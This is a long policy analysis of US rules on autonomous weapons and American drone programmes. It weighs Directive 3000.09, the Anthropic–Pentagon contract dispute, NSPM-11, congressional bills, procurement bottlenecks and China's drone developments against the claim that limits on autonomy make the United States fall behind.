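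The Army then has to test the drone in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, check its resistance to hacking and look for unexpected behaviour. It also has to confirm that programmers can quickly retrain the software on new data. These standards apply to semi-autonomous weapons too, so a contractor who left the choice of target to an operator would avoid the senior review but not the tests. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon doesn't have to be perfect, or so cautious that it never fires.

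The Army needs a second approval before units get the drone for operational use. In this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the officials look at results instead of plans. They check the test findings, the operators' training, the finished legal review and the arrangements for detecting changes in field conditions large enough to cause failures. Soldiers can practise with the drone in exercises before this approval.

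Suppose the drone is in service and the enemy starts disguising its launchers as cargo trucks, so programmers retrain the recognition software. Testers must then check that the update hasn't weakened any critical safety feature, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. If the update adds a new operating state, such as landing beside a road and waiting, that state may need its own tests. If it changes how the drone moves between states, for instance from searching to attacking, operational tests may have to be repeated on the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides whether these tests are needed.

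The senior officials review the drone again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not specify how much change that takes. Retraining the software to recognize disguised targets would probably fall within the earlier approval, but sending the drone after fuel trucks in a city probably would not.

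Of the directive's requirements, retesting could cause the most delay in a war. If the enemy changed its disguises every four weeks and each update took a week to test, the drone would spend at least a quarter of the war with outdated software. Much of that delay would exist without the directive, because a commander also wants to know whether an update will make the drone miss launchers or hit friendly trucks. An operator-guided drone with similar software would need retesting too, so little of the delay comes from rules specific to autonomous weapons.

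In an emergency, the Army could try to skip the senior review. The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can request a waiver for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define, and the deputy secretary of defense can grant it. The waiver covers both approvals but not the testing standards or the law of war. One official can therefore lift the directive's most demanding part. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country gives up little by keeping this kind of limit even if its rival does not, provided that it has already developed and tested the weapon.

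### What counts as human judgment

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It never uses the phrase "human in the loop". American officials have deliberately kept the requirement vague. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the setting in which a weapon operates. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government added that it can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

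With the launcher-hunting drone, a commander could exercise all of this judgment before launch. The commander might know that the valley holds enemy launchers and no civilian traffic, and might limit the search to one hour. That level of judgment could well be "appropriate", although no person would see the target before the drone hit it. Sending the same drone over a busy port would be much harder to justify.

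Officials often describe a stricter practice than the rule requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be true, but the department could change the practice without amending the directive. The targeting doctrine it revised in April describes such a change. Today "a human initiates actions", while in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the text, which Bloomberg reviewed for an article carried by NDTV.

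It is harder to establish whether the United States has any weapon like the launcher hunter. Officials have not publicly confirmed that they are developing one, though they have said they may have to if competitors do. Just Security concludes that the military probably does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. It says Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

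The directive covers weapons, not the software that commanders use to plan attacks. A program that sorts satellite pictures and recommends a hundred targets is not a weapon system, so it needs no senior review, however quickly officers approve its recommendations. Much of the military's use of AI in 2026 was of this kind. Rewriting the directive would not speed up this use, because the directive does not restrict it.

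### No public record of refusals or delays

There appears to be no public count of the weapons that officials have reviewed, refused or delayed under the directive. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish one, and the Congressional Research Service gives none in its briefing for lawmakers. Some members of Congress should know more, because the defence policy act for fiscal 2025 requires the defence secretary to report to the defence committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver.

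This gap weakens the falling-behind argument more than the opposing one, because anyone who proposes removing a safeguard should be able to name something it has delayed. Michael gave no example in the reported part of his testimony, when he told senators that the policy needed updating, and Hegseth gave none in his reported remarks on the new command. They may have classified examples, but the public can't weigh those.

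The directive could still have slowed American weapons even if officials never refused one, because it sets no deadline for their review. A programme manager who feared a long wait might ask for a drone whose operator picks every target, to avoid the senior review, and jamming might then defeat that drone in a war. A count of refusals would miss such cases. The risk is plausible enough to take seriously, but a deadline for the reviewers would deal with most of it and leave the tests and legal checks in place.

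### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Suppliers can impose limits that the government has not. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" can include them.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not accept this. It already supplied the Pentagon's classified networks and was willing to support military operations, but it wanted to keep contract terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that a person should make the final decision to use force.

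The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how it used the technology. Michael, its research chief, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set the terms. There is a serious argument for this, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. A supplier might also interpret its exclusion more broadly than the military does, perhaps during a war. The term "fully autonomous" is vague enough that the two could honestly disagree about, for example, a swarm that hunts for the scattered remains of a tank formation.

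Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon's policy was no substitute for the exclusion. With the required approvals, the Army could field a weapon like the launcher hunter, which attacks without a final human decision, and the defense secretary could make those approvals easier to get by rewriting the directive. If the rules had already required a person to approve every attack, the exclusion for weapons would have added almost nothing, and the two sides would have had much less to fight about.

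The government ended a contract with Anthropic worth an estimated $200 million. Hegseth also moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that would have forced military contractors to cut ties with it. Anthropic sued in federal court in California in March, and later that month Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking most of the designation. She wrote that the government was punishing the company for bringing public attention to a contract dispute, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal.

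The government did better at the federal appeals court in Washington. The government had also designated Anthropic under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and in April the court declined to suspend that designation. The judges reasoned that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with an "unwanted vendor" during a major conflict, the war with Iran. The order was not a final ruling, but it left the designation in effect for the systems the law covers.

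None of the rulings required the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The department continued cancelling contracts after the California injunction and gave itself 180 days to remove the model from its systems. By early October it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic's refusal delayed an autonomous weapon. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours before the Iran war began, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Claude is a large language model that runs in data centres, whereas the launcher-hunting drone would have to recognise its targets with much smaller software on board. The exclusion would probably have mattered more for planning attacks or coordinating many drones than for guiding a single drone.

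The exclusion was narrow, since Anthropic objected to removing the human decision but not to helping people make it. The military used Claude in its operations against Iran. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

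A supplier's limit binds the government only while no other supplier will do the work. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same exclusion, the Pentagon might have had to accept it or use weaker models. The Pentagon chose to remove Claude, which was probably more disruptive than the exclusion itself.

### The June memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It opens with the falling-behind argument, claiming that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" while competitors went on developing autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum does not name any rule that had delayed an American weapon, or any foreign weapon that had benefited.

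Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year, but he left the content of the revision fairly open. Agencies were to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that their AI was reliable and controllable, and that someone could monitor and correct it. He did not tell the Pentagon to drop the senior review or the testing standards. The title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the memorandum, therefore overstates what the text does on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could satisfy the instructions by cutting the safeguards or by setting a deadline for the reviewers.

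The memorandum is more definite about suppliers, and it reads like a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as an order to drop any AI company that wants to limit the government's use of its products. Officials may apply it that way, but the wording is narrower, because a contract clause limiting use doesn't let a company switch anything off unless the company can also suspend a customer's access for breaking it.

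The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of 2 December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. It could have issued one privately, as it did with the April targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg revealed only in June. But a law passed for fiscal 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, so a secret revision would be hard to keep from Congress. As far as the public can tell, the 2023 version is still in force.

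The missed deadline is weak evidence that the directive matters little, since an administration that considered it a serious obstacle would have had good reason to finish on time. But officials may have disagreed about what to change, or been busy with a war and a new command.

### What Congress would add

Some senators wanted to write limits into law so that a defense secretary could not revise them. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, which it finished on 10 June. Most of the language came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang reports that the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

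Much of the Senate text would turn the existing directive into law, including the senior review and the phrase about appropriate human judgment. It would also go further. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- keep records of how they selected their targets

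These additions could be a real restriction. The launcher hunter has no radio link, so an operator couldn't supervise it in flight or take control of it. A timer that ends the search isn't manual control, though the Army might argue that it is a way of ending the attack. Read strictly, the Senate's rules could exclude weapons that the 2023 directive allows, and they would do so where the military has the best reason to want autonomy, under heavy jamming. A committee that urged the Pentagon to maximise its use of autonomy presumably did not intend this, and the Pentagon's lawyers would look for a looser reading. Still, this bill is a better example than the directive of a limit that might put the United States at a disadvantage.

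The committee's only outright ban is on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to forbid AI in nuclear targeting as well. It also proposed a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the evidence the debate lacks.

The effect of the testing rules would depend on who does the testing. The bill would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that these weapons work as expected, but the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The same bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with authority over its own operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command might test more realistically because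 it would know how units use the weapons, but it would also be under pressure to field the equipment it tested.

The House bill, passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, covers autonomy less fully. It would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive to take account of many of the same issues, but would leave the details to the department. It would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so some version of the Senate's repository is more likely to become law than the stricter rules on operator control.

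The Senate had not begun debating its own version by then, because a 14 July vote to do so failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The Democrats who blocked the debate also delayed limits that their own colleagues had written, but their reasons were unrelated to those limits. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget.

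Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise just after Thanksgiving. No final text had appeared by 2 December, so it was still unknown whether any of the Senate's rules would become law. If the committees don't finish before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will lapse and lawmakers will have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers.

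## What slows American drone programmes

If officials can't name a weapon that Directive 3000.09 has held up, something else probably explains why the United States has so few cheap drones. "We were caught flat-footed by the drone warfare in Ukraine and Russia," Michael told a conference in November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The argument that limits on autonomy make the United States fall behind holds only if those limits explain a good part of that shortage.

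### From an idea to a unit

The operator-guided version of the launcher-hunting drone is a useful test case because it needs no senior review and most of its delays have causes other than limits on autonomy.

The Army first has to agree that it needs the drone and specify what it must do. Until 2025 this meant going through a Pentagon-wide requirements process. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, calls it "infamously onerous" in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), his study for the Carnegie Endowment. The Pentagon has since abolished the process, but Steckler thinks this also removed something useful, because companies need to know what to build.

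Drone programmes also depend on money that Congress usually provides a year at a time and for stated purposes. That suits a warship better than a drone that may be obsolete before the next budget. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Steckler that he left a meeting with House appropriators feeling as if he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". He said they had demanded a line-by-line account of his plans when he needed room to experiment.

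Contractors can now build prototypes, but many projects end at that stage. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) describes several "valleys of death", gaps between research, prototype and mass production where good ideas lose support. Kathleen Hicks was deputy defence secretary from 2021 to 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. Of the first 23 projects that one Defence Department scheme tested in the field, only nine were mature enough for the armed services to take further, though some of the other 14 presumably deserved to stop.

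The software needs a large set of labelled pictures to learn what a launcher looks like. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. The finished program must also run on a processor small enough for a drone to carry.

Testing can take much longer than building. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that finds targets, in 2012. The helicopter first flew a year later but wasn't cleared for operations until 2019. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, mainly by accepting that some drones will fail at the front.

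Before a unit can use the drone, signals officers have to find a radio frequency that friendly jammers and other drones won't disrupt. Security officials also have to approve its software for use on military networks. Hicks and Sherman mention this approval among the areas officials began to reform after identifying more than 40 barriers to innovation.

Finally, a factory has to make the drone in quantity, and soldiers have to learn to fly it. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, but Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. A more autonomous drone would probably require less skill to operate, so a rule that keeps a person at the controls probably does slow training.

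It is hard to say how many months each step adds. The closest figure comes from Hicks and Sherman, who report that a team set up in 2022 to clear internal obstacles brought selected programmes into service two to four years sooner on average. They are describing their own administration's work on programmes it chose, so the typical gain may be smaller. Even a quarter of the reported gain would be longer than any delay that officials have publicly blamed on the directive.

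### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops by fielding thousands of "attritable" autonomous systems within two years. Attritable systems are cheap enough for a commander to risk losing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other uses, secured $200 million for fiscal 2024 and requested another $500 million for fiscal 2025.

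By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had apparently fielded only hundreds of drones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had run the programme until earlier that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and suggested there were "thousands more on contract". This is a reasonable defence of his record, and it suggests that at least some of the delay came after the Pentagon had decided to buy the drones.

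Steckler reports that most of the drones delivered were Switchblades. These are semi-autonomous weapons, so they probably never needed the senior review, but the programme still missed its target.

The Switchblade was also a strange choice for a programme meant to field drones in large numbers. It costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. At that price, the first $500 million would have bought 5,000 Switchblades, with nothing left for boats, software or other aircraft.

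Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the poor result. Hicks had avoided creating a separate budget line, which she presented as a way to move quickly without "new bureaucracy". But the money came through the Army, Navy and Air Force, so the Replicator team had to use those services' existing contracting arrangements. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers making the decisions may have lacked the technical knowledge needed. After the committee chose the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another the munition.

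According to DroneXL (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported on 26 September 2025 that the Pentagon had handed Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The newspaper also found technical causes. In passages quoted by Responsible Statecraft, it reported that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones together.

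The missing software is the problem most closely related to autonomy. But the Pentagon wanted it and had hired seven companies to work on autonomy and command software, so the cause was a failure in engineering or procurement rather than a lack of permission.

In October 2023, less than two months after the launch, military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines", except in limited cases outside its normal rules. His forecast deserves more weight than explanations officials gave after the deadline, when they had reputations to protect.

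### Eight bottlenecks, and which of them limit autonomy

Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups, based on his own service and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian soldiers, companies and academics. The last column below applies his categories to the falling-behind argument, which he doesn't address in this form.

| Bottleneck | An example from Steckler's study | Is it a limit on autonomy? |
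|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Recognition software that fits on a small device performs about 30% worse than the laboratory version | No |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, although some units left the Shadows at home | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices shared responsibility for the Switchblade | No |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Partly, when campaigners or AI companies oppose autonomous weapons |
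| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | No |
| Testing and evaluation | Tests take about 15% of the development cost of guided weapons | Partly, because autonomy gives testers more to check |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without guidance on how to fight with them | No |
| Oversight | Pilots waited up to an hour for permission to fire in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Yes, on use |

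Steckler doesn't measure how much time each bottleneck adds, and the categories overlap, so the table doesn't show that autonomy limits cause an eighth of the delay.

Oversight is the only group made up mainly of human control over force. The delay it causes could matter a great deal in battle, since a missile launcher can drive away while a pilot waits an hour for permission to fire. But the pilots in Steckler's example were flying under ordinary rules of engagement, and in Iraq in the early 2000s the wait was about five minutes. Commanders can shorten the wait by changing their orders. Slow permission to fire also doesn't explain why a unit lacks drones.

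Cultural inertia has probably done more to slow drone programmes. In 2016 Michael Lundy, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre, argued against investing in more drones because "you start taking away from manned platforms". Steckler's squadron won an Army award in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters, an effort he now considers a wasted decade. The Army was free to buy more drones throughout this period but preferred helicopters.

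In a war with China, Steckler expects political and paperwork delays to ease quickly, much as Washington reorganised industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but shortages of parts and factory capacity to last. If he is right, loosening the rules on autonomy in peacetime gives the United States a head start on one of the easier problems, and the time would be better spent building factories and finding substitutes for Chinese parts.

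### American and Ukrainian drone numbers

Michael told the November conference that the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has about 500,000 in stock, and that Ukraine estimates it will build 8 million to 10 million in 2026. These figures don't show how fast American production has grown, because the first is past output, the second is a stockpile and the third is Ukraine's estimated production for a single year. Michael was also comparing his own administration with its predecessor, and it's unclear from the report of his remarks what he counted as a drone.

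His colleague Travis Metz, second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave a narrower comparison in July. Metz oversees Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme to buy small attack drones. Part of the much larger fiscal 2027 request has the same name. He told Reuters that the programme would have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027, according to HotNews.ro's *Pentagonul recunoaște că SUA se află la ani distanță de capacitatea Ucrainei*. Ukraine was making about 500,000 comparable drones a month, so the American order equals about 12 days of Ukrainian production.

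Deliveries were further behind than orders. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reported in June that Neros had shipped its full order of 2,400 drones, while nine other companies had shipped about 560 between them.

| Source and date | United States | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Times, June 2026 | 20,000 attack drones on order, about 3,000 shipped | No figure |
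| Metz, July 2026 | Just under 200,000 attack drones to be on order by February 2027 | 6 million to 7 million to be made in 2026 |
| Michael, November 2026 | About 500,000 drones of all kinds in stock | 8 million to 10 million to be made in 2026 |

Michael's stockpile figure is hard to reconcile with the other two rows. Most of the 500,000 drones must have come from outside Drone Dominance, unless the programme sped up enormously between June and November. He may have counted small surveillance drones or other types, which would make the comparison with Ukraine's attack drones less useful.

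Whatever the right American figure, limits on autonomy can't explain much of this gap, because people fly the vast majority of Ukraine's drones themselves, through a camera on the nose. The drone that won the first Drone Dominance competition in 2026, scoring 99.3 out of 100, counts especially against the falling-behind argument. It trails up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable back to its pilot, so jammers have no radio signal to attack. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy, and this drone achieves it with a human pilot.

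American rules that increasingly bar Chinese components from military drones do slow production. The final goal of a framework the government revised in July 2026 is an entirely domestic supply chain. Metz said the "vast majority" of drones from an earlier round of buying probably had Chinese motors, but none of those in the next competition could. He called meeting the standard increasingly difficult. One manufacturer quoted by Steckler said building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", which sounds exaggerated as a general figure. Labour adds to the cost, since American manufacturing workers earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones.

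The parts rule is justified because China could stop supplying motors and batteries in a war. The rule also slows production, which officials accept for the sake of security. If that delay is tolerable to protect the supply of drones, it is harder to dismiss a shorter delay for making sure they attack the right targets as helping China.

American industry can sometimes move fast under the existing rules. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. LUCAS shows how much depends on choosing a simple design and a company that can build it, though a weapon that selects its own targets might not get through review as quickly.

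### New offices and a new command

Hegseth's remedies mostly concern buying and organisation. In a July 2025 memo, he told the armed services to treat small drones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft, and allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy and test them. That year he also promised "tens of thousands" of small drones in 2026 and "hundreds of thousands" by 2027, according to Siegel in *Pentagon Revvs Up Drone Attack Mission*. The memo removed several obstacles for units that wanted drones but left Directive 3000.09 unchanged.

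A year later he put one manager, who reported directly to senior leaders, in charge of uncrewed systems. The manager's office brought together the Defense Innovation Unit, a task force on defence against drones and the group that had inherited Replicator, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. On 4 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the office had delivered more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. These included more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 attack drones.

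Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026, is a one-year effort to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads it with Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL. Their office can recommend moving money between programmes and is meant to test a buying process that brings soldiers, engineers and manufacturers together. The National Law Review expects the services to keep most of the money and purchasing. Replicator's officials complained about that arrangement, so West may run into the same trouble unless Hegseth regularly overrules the services for him.

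The command is still a plan. Vincent reports that on 30 November West and Strasiser set 1 October 2027 as the target date for initial operations. He also reports that the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The president can create the command under existing law, though the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. The command may need new legislation to get powers over budgets and buying like those of Special Operations Command, which buys much of its own equipment. The organisers wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

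None of these measures changes which weapons may select a target or who must approve them. The new buying process comes closest, because its emphasis on rapid testing could become an excuse for weaker tests. The June presidential memorandum is the only recent measure aimed at the directive. Hegseth's choice of remedies suggests that he considers slow buying and scattered responsibility bigger problems than the directive.

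### Whether caution stops programmes before they start

All of this evidence comes from existing programmes, so it would not include any autonomous weapon that an officer or company never proposed for fear of the review.

Steckler's account of the Pentagon makes such fear believable. Officials added rules after each failed programme, and in his view the department now rewards compliance over everything else. An open-ended review could be enough to discourage an officer there.

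Commanders can also be more cautious than the rules require. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. He also notes that the military has no rules of engagement for autonomous systems, so a commander who received one would have little official guidance on when to use it.

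A shortage of reviewers may also slow programmes. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut nearly 74% of its staff. A year later, War on the Rocks reports, the Pentagon went from one to eight companies supplying advanced AI to its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluators or legal capacity. If a smaller staff has to review more autonomous weapons, each will probably wait longer, even without stricter rules. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait without removing any safeguard.

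The public record fits the deterrence theory but doesn't prove it. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that in November 2023, 11 years after the first directive, it was unclear whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, and a spokeswoman wouldn't say. If it wasn't assessing any, the review might have deterred people from submitting one, or nobody might have had a weapon good enough to submit.

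Ukraine's experience makes the second explanation more likely, at least for small drones. The Pentagon's directive doesn't bind Ukrainian forces, who face heavy jamming and are fighting for their country's survival. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still outperform the autonomous systems available. The autonomy in wide use there mostly helps drones navigate or reach targets their pilots have already chosen. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An American drone could have both functions without senior review.

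The comparison is weaker for large aircraft, which can carry better sensors and more computing power. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for machines such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. Pacific distances would also rule out a fibre-optic cable and make radio links harder to maintain. If the review does discourage programmes, the harm should therefore grow as the technology improves, even if it has been small so far.

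The Army may soon provide a test of whether the senior review slows programmes. On 1 October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up work on several kinds of autonomous equipment so that it can field them by fiscal 2028. They include "autonomous fires", meaning artillery or missiles. If any of these weapons selects its own targets, it will normally need the senior review, and the defence committees could ask how long the review took.

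## China's military drones and the industry behind them

The falling-behind argument depends on China gaining ground, and much of the public evidence for this is hardware China has displayed. On 3 September 2025, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched a parade in Beijing marking 80 years since the defeat of Japan. Trucks carried several models of jet-powered drone meant to fly beside crewed fighters. The parade also included uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones, according to QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a repost of the opening of a *Foreign Affairs* article.

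### What a parade can prove

After this parade, Pentagon officials reportedly concluded that America was lagging in uncrewed combat aircraft. The New York Times published the claim in April 2026. OODA Loop's *Mutually Automated Destruction*, a brief that relays the article's opening, attributes it to three defence and intelligence officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. The officials may have seen secret intelligence that supports the conclusion. But "lagging" could mean having fewer aircraft, having worse ones or fielding them later, and a parade alone is poor evidence for any of these.

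A drone carried through a parade on a truck does not have to be able to fly. When satellite images of a rehearsal base revealed the new drones that June, TWZ's *China's New Drone Wingmen Look Set For Military Parade Unveiling* cautioned that they might be mockups. After the parade, analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes studied two tailless designs that Chinese announcers had called "unmanned air dominance planes" and judged that both were probably prototypes for operational testing. The United States was at a similar stage. The first of its two competing prototypes flew a week before the parade, and the second eight weeks after.

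Military displays have misled American analysts before. In July 1955, Western observers watched the Soviet air force fly ten new long-range bombers over Moscow. By the usual account, the same ten then circled back with eight more, so the observers counted 28. American intelligence then forecast a fleet of hundreds that never appeared.

Photographs of a full-size drone at a parade show its shape and number of engines, which help engineers estimate its range and payload. Displaying several designs at once suggests that Beijing is paying several teams to develop them. But a parade doesn't show how many drones a factory makes each month or whether their radios would work under jamming.

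### Combat aircraft without pilots

The evidence is better for the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone that looks like a small tailless bomber. Satellites photographed three of them at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet, over several weeks in August and September 2025. According to TWZ's *China's Stealth Sharp Sword Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles Deployed To Operational Airbase*, the deployment is consistent with an operational test and may mean the drone is already semi-operational. China therefore has at least three GJ-11s, but there appears to be no reliable public figure for the total.

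In November 2025 the Chinese air force showed a GJ-11 drone flying with its J-20 stealth fighters. A year later, the state-run Global Times reported in *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* that a commentator on state television said the drone had achieved combat capability because it had hit its target on the first attempt in training. That is a generous standard, since one hit shows only that the drone can release and guide a weapon against a target and on a day chosen by the air force.

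The naval version, the GJ-21, has given a more impressive demonstration. Global Times reports that in late October it took off from and landed on the *Sichuan*, a new type of assault ship. Landing a jet on a ship is hard, and China has now shown that it can do so without a pilot. A photograph that The Aviationist (2026) analysed in May shows the bar that connects the drone's nose wheel to a ship's catapult.

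The US Navy did the same in 2013 with the X-47B, a similar stealth drone, but then dropped it and chose to buy a refuelling drone instead. China did so 13 years later but may still be the first to put such an aircraft into service. If so, that will be because the Navy preferred a different drone, since no rule on autonomy stopped it from buying the X-47B.

China's wingmen, the drones meant to accompany fighters, are further from service. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military analyst, told the state-run Global Times in November 2026 that genuine wingmen need highly advanced AI and were still under development. He also expects crewed aircraft to direct simpler drones. His admission is more credible than a claim of success would be, because state media have an incentive to make Chinese weapons sound finished.

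China may also have a cruder kind of combat drone in larger numbers. It has displayed a J-6, a fighter designed in the 1950s, converted to fly without a pilot. Such a drone could carry a bomb on a one-way flight or make Taiwan waste an expensive missile on it. *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China's Airpower* (Aita, 2026) traced the origins of obsolete fighters parked along the Taiwan Strait. Some of them may be conversions, but satellite images can't easily show whether a jet still needs a pilot.

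Reconnaissance drones are the part of China's fleet most clearly in routine use. In November 2026 state television broadcast footage of a WZ-7, which can fly at 20,000 metres, patrolling over Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. A second type, the WZ-9, flew intermittently from a South China Sea base in December 2024. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the latest of the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress, therefore calls it semi-operational. A satellite image from 26 March 2026, published with TWZ's *China's Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base*, shows two very large stealth drones outside their hangars at the Malan test base.

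The Pentagon's report came out after the parade but mostly covers 2024 and early 2025. Its account of the drone industry describes new models but gives no production figures. Any figure for how many combat drones China builds in a year comes from secret intelligence or guesswork.

### Drones that release other drones

The main problem with small drones over the Pacific is their short range, which a large drone can solve by carrying them most of the way to a target. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, Chinese companies exhibited aircraft with modules for releasing swarms in flight, along with truck-mounted launchers, according to the Pentagon's report.

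The best-known Chinese drone carrier is the Jiutian, which weighs about 16 tonnes fully loaded and first flew in December 2025. Its makers also advertise it for carrying cargo and restoring communications after disasters. The first flight tested the airframe, which is a separate problem from releasing dozens of drones without collisions and communicating with them afterwards.

The GJ-11 might do a similar job on a smaller scale. The state television commentator said its weapons bay could hold loitering munitions, which it would release before coming within range of enemy air defences. He did not report any test of this.

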